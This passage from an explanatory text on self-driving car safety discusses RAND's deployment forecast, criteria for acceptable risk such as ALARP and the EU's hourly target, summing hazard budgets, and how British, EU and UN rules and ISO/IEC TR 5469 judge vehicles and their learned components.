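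The people the system kills in year 1 are different from those it saves in year 7, and comparing the totals doesn't establish whether it is acceptable for a city to impose that exchange on them.

### RAND's forecast and what happened

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) applied this reasoning to the whole United States. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled 500 futures with different assumptions about how fast people would buy automated cars and how fast the cars would improve. Early release saved more lives than waiting in all 500 futures over the long term, and in most over the short term.

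In one scenario, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver. They become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of all miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another scenario, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

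Much of this result depends on the starting point. A car that is 10% safer on its first day saves lives immediately, so there is no early loss to recover, unlike in the city's case. The forecast also assumes that cars improve faster when they drive more. RAND argued that the small test fleets of 2017 were gathering miles too slowly. It disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of a company developing automated vehicles and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

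Neither scenario has come about. Consumers could not buy such cars in 2020, and California's commercial robotaxi service began in August 2023. According to Streetsblog, trips, miles and passengers there have since grown by an average of 15% a month, or more than fivefold a year. Still, by June 2026 Waymo had covered only 271 million driverless miles in total, about one for every 12,000 miles that Americans drove in 2024 alone. NHTSA counted 39,254 deaths over 3,294 billion miles that year. At that rate, even a perfect record over Waymo's distance would have saved only about three lives.

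Deployment has weakened the argument that self-driving cars need wide use to become safe. Waymo's vehicles have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same kinds of streets. That improvement is much larger than the 10% in RAND's early scenario, and Waymo reached it with a few small fleets. The public record doesn't show how much of the improvement came from driving and how much from simulation or better sensors. It also doesn't show how quickly the vehicles improved with use, and the city's decision depends on that rate.

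A different argument against unnecessary delay still holds. If a fleet is already much safer than the drivers it replaces, preventing it from expanding leads to avoidable deaths each year, whether or not the fleet improves further.

Kalra also warned that a backlash against one crash could "grind the industry to a halt", and thought driverless cars should probably be released when their driving was somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. The backlash came in 2023, after the Cruise robotaxi dragged the pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. The crash ended Cruise's service but did not stop other companies, and Waymo kept operating in the same city.

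## Judging whether the expected harm is acceptable

A city deciding whether to admit a driverless fleet needs a criterion for how much harm is acceptable. Suppose the fleet uses Detector B, which would cause 2 deaths per billion kilometres. At an average of 40 km/h, a billion kilometres takes 25 million hours, so the rate is 8 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. That rate can be acceptable under one criterion and too high under another.

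### Criteria in use

Car safety standards aim for the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 calls a risk unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", which doesn't give engineers a numerical threshold. Koopman and Widen describe how NHTSA applies the idea in the United States. The agency acts when a vehicle violates a specific federal standard or, less often, when the agency can link a pattern of crashes to the vehicle. It has not historically considered whether the vehicle reduces harm overall, so a fleet that is safer than human drivers can still be recalled.

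A positive risk balance means less harm than human drivers cause, so whether a fleet achieves it depends on which drivers it is compared with. The criterion appears in a 2017 report by a German government ethics commission. Koopman and Widen point out that the commission proposed other restrictions too, such as a ban on using personal characteristics to choose victims in an unavoidable crash, but that industry discussions usually focus on the risk balance.

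British safety law requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means a developer has to keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. Suppose an extra radar would cost $2 million for a whole fleet and prevent 0.1 deaths over the fleet's life. At the American value of $14.2 million per death prevented, the benefit is $1.42 million. The radar fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP probably requires it, because a cost of 1.4 times the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate. If the radar prevented only 0.01 deaths, the cost would be 14 times the benefit and the developer could probably leave it out.

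A fleet that is safer than human drivers already meets the positive risk balance criterion, but ALARP still requires any further risk reduction that is reasonably practicable. ALARP is harder to apply to learned components because nobody can predict how much harm another round of training would prevent.

Some regulators set numerical targets, such as the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic failures. EU Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, and lets manufacturers use another measure if they can justify it. The two figures differ by a factor of 100, but they measure different things. The aviation limit applies to each type of failure separately, and one such failure can kill hundreds of people, whereas the EU figure covers all deaths together.

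The fleet with Detector B meets the EU figure at 40 km/h. At 80 km/h, the same 2 deaths per billion kilometres would be 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which exceeds it. An hourly target is therefore easier for slower vehicles to meet, so an analyst should also report the rate per kilometre. The American rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 30 mph, roughly three times the EU figure.

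By the zero-event bound, a fleet would have to run for 30 million hours without a death to show that it meets the EU figure. The lidar calculation's bound of one crash per 126 hours is far too high to show this. Even if only one crash in 1,000 were fatal, the bound on deaths would be about 80 times the EU figure.

### Adding up the hazards

Car makers usually judge hazards one at a time. According to Koopman and Widen, they reduce the risk from each hazard until it is no longer unreasonable and then consider the vehicle safe. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require calculating the vehicle's total risk. UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks, and ISO 14971 requires makers of medical devices to evaluate each risk and the overall risk.

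Aviation authorities derived their target for each type of catastrophic failure from a limit for all systems together. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, so the authorities set the overall limit at 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic types of failure, which gives 10⁻⁹ for each. If an aircraft had 300 such types, each could meet its target while the total was three times the overall limit.

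The same thing can happen with the city vehicle. Suppose its total budget is 100 deaths per billion hours, which equals the EU's 10⁻⁷ per hour, and its developer accepts any single hazard below 20. The figures in the table are invented.

| Hazard | First design | Revised design |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to brake for a pedestrian | 19 | 9 |
| Fails to brake for a cyclist | 17 | 10 |
| Turns in front of an oncoming car | 16 | 2 |
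| Runs into a stopped vehicle | 15 | 8 |
| Fails to give way at a junction | 14 | 9 |
| Changes lane into a motorcycle | 16 | 12 |
| Brakes for a phantom object | 12 | 12 |
| Stops in a live traffic lane | 11 | 14 |
| Moves off with a person underneath | 13 | 5 |
| Meets a condition nobody tested | 17 | 14 |
| Total | 150 | 95 |

Each hazard in the first design passes on its own, but the total is 50% over budget. The revised vehicle drives more slowly, avoids turns across traffic and checks underneath itself before moving off. It also stops in traffic lanes more often. With a budget for the total, the developer can accept the extra stops because the other changes prevent far more deaths than the extra stops cause.

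A total is also harder to manipulate, because splitting a hazard into ten lowers the rating of each part but leaves the sum unchanged. Expected deaths can be added even when hazards are linked, such as when they depend on the same camera. But linked hazards make it more likely that many people are hurt at once, so the analyst should examine shared causes separately.

If an analyst adds ten upper bounds, each with 95% confidence, the confidence that all ten hold could be as low as 50%, because the ten 5% chances of error can add up. Guaranteeing 95% confidence in the total requires 99.5% confidence in each bound. If a test produces no events, the bound for each hazard is then 5.3/n instead of 3/n, so reaching the same bound takes about 77% more testing. If all the evidence comes from one road record, the analyst can avoid this extra testing by counting deaths from all hazards together.

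The developer should also keep the limit on each hazard. Without it, a vehicle could stay within its overall budget while one hazard, such as failing to brake for pedestrians, caused 90 of its 95 deaths.

### What a net comparison leaves out

Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. A city with 100 road deaths a year, including 20 pedestrians, would then have 50, including 40 pedestrians, while deaths among everyone else would fall from 80 to 10. This is a positive risk balance, but it moves risk from people in vehicles to pedestrians, who may never use the service. They raise the same concern about emergency crews working at the roadside, and about companies that test immature vehicles mainly in disadvantaged districts.

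Judging a vehicle only by net harm can also mean excusing negligent behaviour. Suppose a study found that rolling through stop signs at empty junctions prevents rear-end collisions and makes travel safer overall. Koopman and Widen expect that people would still consider the risk unreasonable, because the manufacturer would have automated a traffic violation. If the vehicle then hit a pedestrian it had failed to detect, the manufacturer could be liable for negligent driving. A human driver who did the same could not excuse it by citing twenty years without a crash.

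People who favour the net comparison reply that if the city rejects the technology, 50 more people die every year than if it accepts. The British Department for Transport makes a related argument in *Automated vehicles* (2026), its consultation on safety principles. It decided against a standard higher than that of a careful and competent driver partly because it expects the extra requirements to delay deployment and its safety benefits.

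This reply is strongest when the city must either accept the technology as it is or keep its human drivers, but often the developer could change the design. Suppose one more year of work would cut annual pedestrian deaths from 40 to 18. Compared with deploying the unmodified design now, waiting would lead to 50 more deaths in that year but 22 fewer in each later year, so total deaths would be lower after about 2.3 further years.

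That comparison assumes that the developer would never improve the design after release. If the developer would make the same change just as quickly with the vehicles already on the road, releasing them now saves 50 more lives than waiting. The city therefore has to judge whether the developer would still make the change once it has its permit. The city also has to decide whether it may accept 20 additional pedestrian deaths in that year to prevent 70 other deaths, and it cannot settle that question with crash data.

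### Rules that combine several limits

Under Koopman and Widen's definition of acceptable safety, a limit on net risk is one constraint among several. Others can limit individual risks or patterns of harm. A city could, for example, set three conditions:

- Total deaths must be lower than with careful human drivers.
- Deaths in any group of road users must not rise above their present level.
- The vehicle must not be programmed to break traffic law, except on the instructions of police or emergency crews.

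The unmodified technology fails the second condition because pedestrian deaths rise from 20 to 40. The modified version passes it, with 18 pedestrian deaths. A vehicle designed to roll through stop signs fails the third condition regardless of its crash record.

Such limits can increase total deaths, and the analyst should calculate by how much. Suppose the modified version causes 28 deaths a year, 18 of them pedestrians, and a rival design causes 24, 22 of them pedestrians. The second condition excludes the rival, so the city accepts four more deaths a year in total to keep pedestrian deaths from rising. If the city allowed deaths in any group to rise by 10%, the rival would meet the condition.

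The British draft sets such a limit in its sixth principle, under which self-driving vehicles should improve road safety for all, "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The department explains that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety, but the word "disproportionate" seems to permit some increase in risk.

Limits for small groups are also hard to check. Waymo's collisions with cyclists, for example, were too few to show whether its rate was above or below that of human drivers. A regulator enforcing a limit for cyclists would need a longer record, or would have to measure a more common event, such as hard braking close to a cyclist, and show that it predicts injuries.

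### The standard in current law

European rules mostly define "unreasonable risk" by comparison with a good driver. Nolte and colleagues found that UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that may ask a driver to take over, and the EU's regulation 2022/1426 both define a risk as unreasonable if it is higher overall than with a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Only the EU regulation ties this comparison to the operational design domain. Without that link, a manufacturer could compare a vehicle restricted to easy roads with people who drive on all roads.

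The German regulation sets two standards. One passage requires that a vehicle not endanger people significantly beyond the usual risk of local traffic, while another requires tests that can show it is safer than human-driven vehicles. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would meet the first requirement and fail the second.

New UN rules on automated driving systems cover vehicles with or without a driver on board. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that countries approved two identical sets of rules on 24 June 2026, one for each of two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, Canada and China, does not provide for this mutual recognition.

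Neither set of rules binds manufacturers yet. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the 1958 agreement on 30 July 2026 that their version, UN Regulation 185, will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. Blocking it would take objections from 13 of the 62 members by the end of January 2027. The 1998 version needs separate national legislation or rule-making. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process and can notify the UN if it finds it cannot adopt the rules.

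The UN text requires a vehicle to drive at least as safely as "a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the American car industry, supports the rules overall. But it objects that this standard has no measurable baseline and no stated method for proving that a vehicle meets it. It also objects to a clause that the vehicle's driving "shall not cause collisions", since no driving system can rule out every collision. It would prefer a standard based on unreasonable risk.

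The industry's objection to an absolute ban on collisions is sound, but its proposed replacement would be no easier to measure. Under UN Regulation 157, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than it would be with a competent and careful driver, so the replacement could result in the same standard the industry criticises.

The drafters relied on argument and monitoring instead of setting a pass mark. In a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the rules depend more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and reports from the road than on strict tests. A British proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have manufacturers explain how they apply the competent-driver standard. They could compare the vehicle with a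 model of a reference driver or assess its behaviours. This approach is flexible, but it could let two manufacturers meet the same legal standard with quite different injury rates.

Britain is writing its own principles under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and for roads to be safer with these vehicles than without them. The department's draft sets the standard at safety "equivalent" to that of such drivers. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported a competent-and-careful standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious one.

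The draft has no numerical target. The department gives several reasons, including that British trials will be too small to produce statistically significant results in the near future, that crash rates vary between types of road, and that crash data become available only after a vehicle is in use. Assessors would instead look for behaviours such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar method for automated lane keeping, in which the reference driver is good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

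It makes sense to judge a human learner driver by behaviour, because someone who handles fifty junctions well will probably handle the next one. Good behaviour gives less assurance with a learned component, which may drive smoothly for an hour and then miss a pedestrian whom any learner driver would see. The department is therefore making an assumption when it expects careful behaviour in assessments to make the whole fleet as safe as careful drivers. The annual monitoring that the Act requires will have to test that assumption.

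The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary documents, gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full British framework.

Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. According to The National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices. Most of these requirements do not apply directly to cars.

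### How much evidence a learned component needs

None of these criteria specifies how much evidence a developer needs for a single learned component. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence* (2024), known as TR 5469, gives advice on this question but sets no requirements. It defines tolerable risk as the level of risk people accept in a given context, based on the current state of the art, so the acceptable level can fall as technology improves.

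TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. In the first, developers can show compliance with existing safety standards. In the second, they cannot show full compliance, but can identify properties and methods that reduce the risk enough. In the third, they cannot identify such properties and methods. The report also defines usage levels based on how the technology affects the system. A detector that directly controls the brakes needs stronger evidence than one that engineers use only to search recordings for test scenes.

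Where compliance cannot be shown directly, TR 5469 divides the work into three stages: acquiring data, learning from it and producing outputs. Developers choose the properties that matter at each stage and derive acceptance criteria for them. For the city vehicle's detector, the criteria might be a minimum number of pictures of wheelchair users, a maximum miss rate on separate test pictures, and a maximum time for producing each box. Meeting all three would support the safety case but not show that the vehicle stays within its risk budget.

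The revised design's budget allows at most 9 deaths per billion hours from failures to brake for pedestrians. If one in ten pedestrians hit by the vehicle dies, the vehicle can hit at most 90 per billion hours. If every dangerous miss by the detector leads to a collision, then by the zero-event bound the developer would need about 33 million hours of driving without such a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that the detector meets this limit.

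Suppose an independent radar brake prevents 99% of these collisions. The detector can then be allowed 100 times as many dangerous misses, which reduces the required test to about 330,000 hours. The developer also has to show that the brake works, which takes about 300 staged trials without a failure, all in situations where the detector fails. If each result has 95% confidence, the confidence in both together is at least 90%. If the radar also tends to miss the pedestrians the detector misses, its success in other situations is weak evidence about the combined risk.

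This evidence applies only to the version the developer tested. TR 5469 warns that a model which keeps learning in use gradually moves away from the behaviour that engineers verified. The new UN rules avoid this problem by excluding systems that rely on real-time learning, as Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* explains. A manufacturer can still retrain the detector and release an update, but must then show how much of the old evidence still applies.

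ISO/IEC is also developing TS 22440, a technical specification that is meant to add requirements to the advice in TR 5469. Part 3, which will contain examples of application, is listed as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Until the series is finished, developers have to justify the amount of evidence in the safety case, and assessors have no published ISO/IEC requirements for learned safety functions in general to check it against.
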